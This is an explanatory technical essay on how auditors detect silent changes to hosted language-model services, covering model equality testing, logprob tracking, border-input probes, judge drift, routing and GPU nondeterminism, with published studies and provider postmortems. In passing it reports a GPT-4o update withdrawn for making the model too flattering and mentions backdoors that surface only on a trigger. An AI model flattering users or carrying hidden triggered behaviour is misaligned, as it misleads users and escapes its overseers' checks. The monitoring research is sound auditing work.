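*How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. One task was to decide whether a number such as 17077 is prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the first version of the study, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

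Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They repeated it with 500 composite numbers that had no factor below 30. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Usually neither version checked the divisors. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had never been able to tell primes from composites, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) had changed its default guess.

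Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own:

| Test numbers | GPT-4 in March | GPT-4 in June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| 500 composites | 70.4% correct | 99.8% correct |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |

The March version did better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because many of these had small factors that are easy to spot. Based on these figures, accuracy would have been about 77% in both months if 24% of the test numbers had been prime.

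The inputs were identical in March and June, so the output mechanism had changed. But the mix of primes and composites determined whether accuracy appeared to collapse, improve or stay the same. Accuracy was also a poor summary of the replies, whose average length fell from 638 characters to 4. Comparing the text directly would have revealed this within a few questions, whether the numbers were prime or composite.

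The effect of an update can also depend on how the prompt is written. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) asked the same two versions of GPT-3.5 to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. After the update, accuracy fell from 77% to 67% with a plain instruction but rose from 73% to 77% when the prompt included two worked examples.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, replace the accuracy score with a comparison of the replies themselves. An auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects replies from a reference and from the service under test. The reference can be a model's published weights, which the auditor runs herself, or the same service at an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that

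π(x) · P(y|x) = π(x) · Q(y|x) for every prompt x and reply y,

where π(x) is the share of queries that use prompt x, P is the reference and Q is the service. Because π is the same on both sides, only the mechanism can differ.

Checking whether two long replies are identical would be of little use, since sampled replies rarely match word for word. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. They then use the maximum mean discrepancy, which here is

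average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between the two.

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service, but a reply from the reference matches a reply from the service at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recompute the result each time.

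Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 Wikipedia extracts as prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The altered models included quantized versions, which store their weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarked versions, which leave a statistical signature in the text. At the 5% significance level, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

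They also fine-tuned a model on computer code. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so its effects tend to show up on unrelated prompts. This is the main reason to expect a few fixed prompts can reveal an update aimed at something else.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Eleven gave replies that matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of the published weights. One endpoint's replies differed from the original Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5's do. Each test cost less than a dollar. Prompts about coding and general instructions revealed more mismatches than Wikipedia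 extracts did.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the method to shadow APIs, unofficial services offering access to well-known models. One service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave different replies from the official models on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a pass would not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

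### Logprob tracking

Sampled replies are an expensive way to learn probabilities. Suppose a model's first token is "Hello" with probability 0.61 before an update and 0.54 after it. An auditor who sees only the tokens needs about 800 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. Some services also return the logprobs of the most likely tokens, which show the difference almost directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues build a very cheap test on them:

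1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output, along with the logprobs of the top tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the service). Repeat this N times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list.
3. Average each token's logprob over the N responses in each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
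5. Shuffle the 2N responses between the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least as large a result.

For instance, if the average logprob of "Hello" goes from −0.50 to −0.62 and that of "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.00, the mean absolute change is (0.12 + 0.20)/2 = 0.16. Averaging the logprobs is necessary because they fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so checking for equality would raise constant false alarms.

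To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 variants of each of five small open models, 290 in all. They made each variant by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gives a larger test result than an unchanged one. The AUC is 0.5 for a method that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect method.

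| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of sending each prompt once an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, so the evidence for a difference in cost is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in accuracy. The benchmark consists largely of very small changes, which model equality testing was not designed to detect. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changed the weights thousands of times less than ordinary fine-tuning did after one step.

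The choice of prompt hardly mattered, as a 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the single letter. The main restriction is access to logprobs, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

### The field study

Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change if the result was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

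| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to several providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

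The 12-standard-deviation rule has no formal guarantee against false alarms, because successive results share most of their data and their distribution is unknown. For a quantity with only a known mean and standard deviation, the best general upper bound on the chance of a result at least 12 standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 145. With hourly checks, that would allow an average of one false alarm per endpoint every six days. The actual rate was far lower. Even if all 37 flags were false, the endpoints' combined 42.8 years of tracking would average one false alarm per endpoint every 14 months.

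This caution makes the field rule less sensitive. A result above 1.0 means that a typical token on the list became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule would miss the "Hello" example, whose result was 0.16, and probably many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory. It could also miss an update that a provider rolls out gradually over several days.

### Border inputs for services without logprobs

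In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Clément Lalanne and colleagues get similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If a model gives its two leading tokens scores that differ by d, it picks the higher one with probability

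p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the two scores are tied and a tiny update moves them apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p goes from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a huge number of queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of queries is enough. If the scores had been 1 apart to begin with, the model would pick the same token every time both before and after the update.

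For two tokens, the information that one reply carries about a small update is proportional to

p(1 − p) · g² / T²,

where g is how fast the update moves the two scores apart. At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the information grows without limit as T falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the division by T², and the information goes to zero. The paper proves the general version of this result and calls it a phase transition.

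Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations between requests make them common in practice. To find them, the auditor sends many random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. She then samples each of these border inputs 50 times as a reference.

The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. But with two equally likely tokens, three new replies are all the same a quarter of the time, so this rule would often give false alarms. Ten replies would reduce the chance to 0.2%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found it more efficient to use five border inputs with three replies each, and to average the change in token frequencies. If nothing has changed, the chance that all five inputs give three identical replies is only about 0.1%.

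On an extended version of the same benchmark, with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at that price, even at temperature 0, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

In a survey of 131 live endpoints, the search found border inputs on 78%. In an earlier trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes has a public explanation. According to its changelog, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026. This is better confirmation than anything in the logprob study, although replacing the whole model is an easy change to detect. The trial's rule required a change to last at least four days, so it was not designed to detect changes quickly, and it too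 lacked a guarantee against false alarms over repeated checks.

A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so the auditor may need to search for new ones each time the model changes.

### Repeated checks and a tolerance for small changes

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which uses the same prompts for every model. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests, converts the replies to embeddings, and compares these with a baseline using a permutation test. To accumulate evidence over time, it combines the p-values from successive tests using e-values, the quantities from which e-processes are built. After an alarm, the latest replies become the new baseline.

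Leshin and colleagues tested their monitor by changing a model on their own server. It detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and different serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The p-values all use the same baseline, so they depend on one another, as they do with a frozen reference set in a conformal martingale. Leshin and colleagues do not give a false-alarm bound that accounts for this dependence.

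On live services, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 triggered an alarm, while the same model was completely stable on its developer's own service. Alarms this frequent may be accurate, but a customer can't investigate one every few hours.

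Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the auditor decide how much change to accept. Their test sends each prompt to both the old model and the current one, and scores both replies between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. It then multiplies a gambler's money by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance and φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier replies to tell the two models' scores apart. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average payoff is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The bets are then fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

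With a tolerance of zero, the test detected models whose safety training the researchers had removed. Even for the versions closest to the original, it detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on five unrelated groups of tasks, each of which made it more toxic. When they set the tolerance to the distance that changing the sampling settings produces, the test flagged all five models every time. As they raised the tolerance towards a model's true distance, the test flagged that model less often.

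The tolerance ε is hard to choose because the distance has no everyday meaning. Richter and colleagues suggest calibrating it against a change that the auditor already considers harmless. For translation, they used the effect of adding examples to the prompt. With that tolerance, the test detected that a better translation model had replaced Llama 3 after about 100 prompts in nearly every run. The auditor also needs the old model's replies, so if the provider is likely to withdraw the old version, she has to collect enough of them in advance.

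### Known updates and what a probe would have seen

In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Chauvin and colleagues recount that xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A new system prompt would probably change the first token's probabilities even in reply to "x", but only a probe sent to Grok on X could have detected this if the instructions on xAI's developer service stayed the same. That probe would have shown when the prompt changed, but not what the new instructions were.

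In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in ChatGPT because the update had made the model too flattering. Any of the sensitive tests could probably have detected that the model had changed, but OpenAI already knew that. To detect the flattery, an auditor would have needed prompts that invite it and a way to score it, as in Richter and colleagues' test.

Probing the right service can be difficult. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a developer service discloses which exact version the chatbot uses. Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. The model behind a name can also change, as when "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. DeepSeek announced those changes in its release notes, so a customer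 could have learned of them without a probe, but software that kept using the name would have received a different model.

### From an alarm to a decision

A probe can show that the output mechanism has changed, but not whether the change matters. Parasail's new hardware may not have affected any customer. One of the 37 changes in the logprob study seems to have affected only how the service displayed its tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same. A cheap probe is therefore best used to decide when to run more expensive tests.

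Those tests should cover the customer's own tasks in some detail. Ma and colleagues found that when an update improved overall accuracy, it almost always made at least one previously correct answer wrong. In one of their datasets, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up 43% of the data. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes grouping tests by the application's risks and blocking an update until it passes each group. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as sentiment and vocabulary, which can at least suggest how the replies have changed.

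### Updates that a probe can miss

A fixed prompt most reliably detects changes that affect the whole model. If a provider adds a filter that blocks only questions about medicines, the reply to "x" stays the same. Richter and colleagues likewise warn that their test is not designed to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. A test of the first token can also miss a change that only makes replies end sooner.

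Probes can miss a change that affects only some requests. If a provider sends a random 1% of traffic to a cheaper model, 24 hourly probes have a 79% chance of all missing it. Changes that affect more requests are easier to detect, such as the serving faults that affected up to 16% of requests to one of Anthropic's models in 2025. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are consistent and distinctive. In simulations, this method detected a substitute model 95% of the time when the substitute handled 15% of requests. It also detected all 155 complete substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models, though so few checks cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

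A provider that wants to hide an update could recognize the probes and answer them with the old model. It can also make probing more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. Contracts may be an obstacle too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so, and they propose a legal exemption for audits in the public interest. They also describe a more direct solution. The hosting company Replicate already labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are using the version they tested.

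A probe that compares a model's current outputs with its earlier ones cannot detect a change in the label mechanism, such as the shop's shorter return period.

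## Where invariance fails for language-model services

Sending the same prompt twice does not guarantee that the model receives the same input twice. The service may add instructions, retrieve documents or pick a different server, and an operator's logs often record none of this. Write C for this unlogged context. The relation between logged prompts and replies is then an average over the possible contexts:

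P(Y | X = x, T = t) = Σ P(Y | x, c) · P(c | x, t),

where the sum runs over every context c. If some contexts become more common, the left-hand side can change and invariance can fail, even though the weights and the response to each full input stay the same. C plays the same role as the hidden cause in the earlier example of question length and difficulty.

### What the log leaves out

Xie counts the decoding rule (how the software picks tokens), the retrieval system and the deployment regime among the things that can determine a response. A fuller list looks like this:

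| Context | How it can change while the weights stay the same |
|---|---|
| System instructions | The operator edits them, or a template inserts today's date |
| Conversation memory | The software summarizes or deletes earlier messages |
| Retrieved documents | Someone edits the returns page that the model searches |
| Tool results | A stock-checking tool reports that an item has sold out |
| Sampling settings | The default temperature or amount of reasoning changes |
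| Routing | More requests go to a cheaper model at busy times |
| Staged releases | A new feature reaches 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone |
| Hardware | Requests move to a different type of chip |

Some changes to a model's input are easy to miss. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared models' outputs on three types of GPU. One model's template put the current date into the system prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different GPUs, although the GPUs were not the cause. Cooper and colleagues had to hold the date constant to get a fair comparison.

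Summarizing long conversations caused a slower change in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a conversation nearly fills the model's input limit, Codex has the model summarize it and starts again from the summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that performance fell as a session accumulated more summaries, and that a growing share of sessions used them. Average performance could therefore fall without any change to the model.

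### A router that follows the time of day

Suppose a service uses two models. The main model answers 90% of questions correctly and the cheaper one 70%. A router sends 5% of requests to the cheaper model at quiet hours and 30% at peak. The overall accuracy is then

quiet hours: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%

peak hours: 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 70% = 84%.

Accuracy falls from 89% to 84% at peak times every day, although the questions and weights stay the same. A monitor that tests for this fall reaches a threshold of 100 after about 405 peak requests. Using a whole day's data as the reference only delays the alarm. If half of all requests arrive at peak times, the daily average is 86.5%, and a CUSUM monitor that tests for a fall from that average to 84% needs about 1,800 peak requests, which a large service may receive in a few minutes.

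This is a false alarm if the operator wants to detect changes to the weights, but a correct one if the operator wants to know whether customers are getting the same service as before, because a customer who asks at peak times is less likely to get a right answer.

Even an operator who cares about the service has little use for a daily alarm about a schedule they chose. They would want to know if the peak share of the cheaper model rose from 30% to 50%, which would reduce peak accuracy to 80%. Comparing each peak period with earlier ones would reveal the change. A customer of a hosted model can make the same comparison without seeing the router, as long as the schedule is regular.

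The evidence that real services have such a daily cycle is weak. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term trend in the 6,930 answers, but they report daily and weekly rhythms that explain about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages and move the score by up to 14 points out of 100. They suspect that the provider saves computation at busy times, but they didn't test this.

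The paper's figures suggest that the true effect is much smaller. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 26 points, so averages of ten independent answers from an unchanging service would have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points. The reported variances imply that the actual figure was about 8.3. The significance test also allowed a 5% chance of a false positive at each of nearly 90 frequencies, so about four frequencies would pass by chance, compared with the six that passed.

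### Other requests in the same batch

Even with the same model, instructions and hardware, a reply can depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. This is because the load can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round after every addition. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

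To save time, a server processes several requests together as a batch. The size of the batch determines how the software divides long sums among the parts of the chip, and so the order of the additions. Because the results are rounded, a different order can give a slightly different sum, so the model's probabilities change slightly with the load on the server. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks highest, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

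Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying replies at temperature 0, a setting that should always select the most probable token. The AI developer's researchers asked an open-weight Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

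Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models under 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and GPU count. Across these, a small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the accuracy was only 1 point, so much of the larger figure probably comes from the small number of AIME problems. In one example, rounding alone moved a token's probability from 49.8% to 46.6%. A sensitive monitor could flag a change of that size as an update.

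Thinking Machines proposes batch-invariant kernels as a remedy. Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, and these add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. But they are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, and improving one kernel reduced that to 42.

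Another group added a similar deterministic mode to SGLang, a program for serving language models. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials in the ordinary mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs where there should have been one, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. Yuan and colleagues reduce these differences by doing the arithmetic with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which makes the rounding errors much smaller. Cooper and colleagues also fix the order of the additions across GPU types. Their method covers only the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, so other parts of the model could still produce differences. The linear layers gave identical results on three types of GPU in all seven test cases, and the whole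 model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with Yuan and colleagues' method.

### Faults that affect only some requests

Rounding differences are mostly noise, but a fault in the serving system can make replies worse without changing the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the service behind its Claude models.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing started sending more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

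The second fault began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic does not report what share of requests these two faults affected.

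The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the models often recover from an isolated mistake. Users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change.

Rare faults are hard to detect from overall accuracy. Suppose that misrouting affects 0.8% of requests and reduces accuracy on them from 90% to 70%. Overall accuracy then falls only to 89.84%, and even a bet designed for this fall would need about 320,000 requests to reach a threshold of 100. If the operator logs which group of servers handled each request, a bet on the affected group needs only about 30 requests from that group, which arrive within about 3,700 requests overall. If the operator doesn't know which of ten groups is affected and divides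 the stake equally among them, the bet needs about 45 requests from the affected group instead of 30.

To trace all three faults, a monitor would have needed the server group, platform, hardware type, batch size and software version for each request, along with the date of every infrastructure change. It would also have needed a record of which messages belonged to the same conversation, because with sticky routing, 20 bad replies in one conversation are much weaker evidence than 20 in separate conversations.

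Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) is a comparable account, in which all three causes were in the product built around the model:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used a medium level of reasoning by default instead of a high one, to reduce delays.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The software should have deleted it only once. The model became forgetful and repetitive.
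- From 16 to 20 April, a new system instruction limited the length of replies. Several weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which performance fell by 3%.

Anthropic gives no overall share of affected requests here either. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The developer service was unaffected, so a probe sent there would not have detected the changes. A monitor of Claude Code would have needed the reasoning level, the system instructions and the exact conversation history sent with each request, none of which are in a log of what users typed.

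OpenAI's investigation of Codex in 2025 shows how such context can help. The team trained models to predict hourly user retention from features such as the software version, time of day, server cluster and hardware, and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which the team then removed. The team also found a sampling bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. According to Tibo, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a change on for some requests, because each one added another possible explanation to check.

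### When the judge changes

A monitor may also raise an alarm because the measure of quality has changed. Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes, using its drafts and clinicians' edits to them. Fewer edits could mean that the supplier had improved the scribe or that clinicians had begun to trust the drafts too much. Zhou and colleagues knew of an update, and rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved.

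A language-model judge creates the same ambiguity. If the average score falls, either the replies have become worse or an unannounced update has made the judge stricter.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two explanations with anchors, a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor. The operator records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
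2. During monitoring, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor for every five live items.
3. One betting monitor watches for a fall in the live scores. Another bets that the gap on the anchors has changed, in either direction.
4. If only the live monitor raises an alarm, the method blames the system. If the anchor monitor raises one first, or within a set number of items after the live monitor, called the guard window, the method blames the judge.

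A change in the system cannot affect the anchors, because the examples and their human scores are fixed. The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, which may trigger the live monitor first.

Li tested the method on two datasets, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries, with two real changes of judge. In the first change, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge and gave slightly higher scores. In the second, the original judge received stricter instructions. Each setting had 60 runs of 1,200 live items, with the change after the first 300. The table compares three ways of monitoring the same anchor scores. The rolling test compares recent scores with the original average at the 5% level after every new score. Li describes this as standard industry practice. The last two columns give the share of runs in which each method detected the change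 and, in brackets, the median delay in live items.

| Data and method | False alarms with no change | Newer judge model | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies: anchor bets | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) |
| Chatbot replies: rolling test | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) |
| Chatbot replies: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) |
| Summaries: anchor bets | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) |
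| Summaries: rolling test | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) |
| Summaries: Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) |

The rolling test has the shortest delays, but many of its detections would probably have occurred without any change. On chatbot replies, it gave a false alarm in 45 of 60 unchanged runs and raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs. So about 29 of 60 runs would have had their first alarm after item 300 even if the judge had stayed the same. These false alarms come from repeated testing. Page–Hinkley avoids this problem with a threshold calibrated on unchanged data, but it often misses the smaller change.

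Detecting a change in the judge is easier than identifying the right cause of a problem. On chatbot replies, with the stricter instructions and a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the problem to the system in 29 of 120 runs. Half of these runs also contained a real fault in the system, but Li's rule is meant to attribute the problem to the judge whenever the judge has changed, because the live scores are then unreliable. A window of 300 items reduced the errors to 10. On summaries, where the stricter instructions had a larger effect, the larger window reduced the errors from 5 to zero. The anchor monitor also has to be fast enough. In a test with a simulated change of judge, Li used only 50 anchors and scored one every 20 items, and the method attributed the problem to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

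The main setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, because a cheap judge scores everything and the strong one scores only a sample. That figure excludes the cost of human scores. Li also describes a version that costs 21% as much, but it misses most real faults in the system.

If the judge becomes stricter only about computer code and few anchors contain code, the gap will barely change. Li also treats the original average gap as exact, because the calculation uses stored scores. A live judge may score the same anchor differently each time, so the measured average is an estimate, and its error could cause a false alarm if the monitor runs for long enough.

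### What the remedies cost

Logging more context is the most direct remedy, but the operator must decide how to use each variable. If the monitor treats the full system prompt as part of the input, an edit to that prompt counts as an input shift, and the monitor will ignore it even if it was a mistake like the length limit in Claude Code. It is better to condition only on context whose changes don't concern the operator, such as a customer's order history. The operator should still record the system prompt and software version, because they can help explain an alarm. Full logs take up storage and contain private data, and a customer of a hosted model can log only what the provider reveals.

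Comparing requests only within a route solves the problem in the earlier example, because each model's accuracy stays at 90% or 70% all day. The comparison can fail if the router chooses a model based on a question's difficulty. Suppose a service receives equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. The main model correctly answers 90% of medium questions and 70% of hard ones, while the cheaper model correctly answers 92% of easy questions and 80% of medium ones. During quiet hours the cheaper model handles only the easy questions, and at peak hours it also handles the medium ones.

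| | Quiet hours | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 80% (medium and hard) | 70% (hard only) |
| Cheaper model | 92% (easy only) | 86% (easy and medium) |

Accuracy falls on both routes even though neither model has changed. The operator has to compare questions of similar difficulty within each route, which leaves less data for each comparison.

An operator can reuse old requests as probe prompts by storing the complete inputs, including retrieved documents and tool results, and sending them to the current system again. If serving is deterministic, a single different output token proves that something has changed. The slower deterministic kernels don't have to run on all traffic. Cooper and colleagues describe LLM-42, a system that generates text quickly. For requests that need reproducible results, it also periodically checks the text against a slower deterministic calculation. Its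 reproducibility guarantee covers only one type of GPU.

A replay on a separate test server would not have found Anthropic's misrouted requests and might not have reproduced a bug that depended on batch size. Anthropic therefore plans to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

An operator who can't log or control the context can set a tolerance. In the routing example, a monitor could accept any accuracy of 84% or more. Suppose a fault reduces accuracy at quiet hours from 89% to 80%. A monitor that used the normal quiet-hour figure would need about 135 requests to reach a threshold of 100, but one with the 84% tolerance would need about 820. The monitor with the tolerance would probably never detect a fall to 85%.

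## Where invariance fails for real-world outcomes

When a model predicts disease, loan defaults or hospital readmissions, its true labels come from the world, and P(Y|X) can change even when the model's full input is logged. Diseases become more or less common, medical records leave out things that affect patients' health, and doctors act on the predictions. Any of these can trigger a monitor of the label mechanism, and the labels needed to investigate the alarm are often late or missing.

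### A disease that becomes more common

Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 95% of people who don't (its specificity). If 1% of 10,000 people have the disease, the test finds 90 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Someone with a positive result has a 90 in 585 chance of being sick, or about 15%. If prevalence rises to 10%, there are 900 true positives and 450 false ones, and the chance rises to about 67%.

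The disease produces test results exactly as before, but P(Y|X) has changed. A bet designed for this change would reach a threshold of 100 after about 44 patients.

Label shift multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor whatever the test result, as with the pneumonia X-rays. Here the odds before the test rise from 1/99 to 1/9, so the odds after either test result are 11 times as high as they were before the shift.

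A doctor who tells patients that a positive result means a 15% chance of disease needs this alarm. The doctor can correct that figure by multiplying the odds of disease by 11, which requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no retraining. A hospital that wants to know whether the test still works should monitor P(X|Y), by tracking the share of positive results separately among sick and healthy people. Vovk's label-conditional martingale is a sequential version of this method.

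P(X|Y) is not always invariant either. If an outbreak brings in many mild cases that are harder to detect, sensitivity falls even though the test is the same. Most medical records also include both causes of a disease, such as age and smoking, and its effects, such as fever. If a hospital starts to see more old people, the average age of its patients with the disease rises, so P(X|Y) changes even if the risk and symptoms at each age stay the same.

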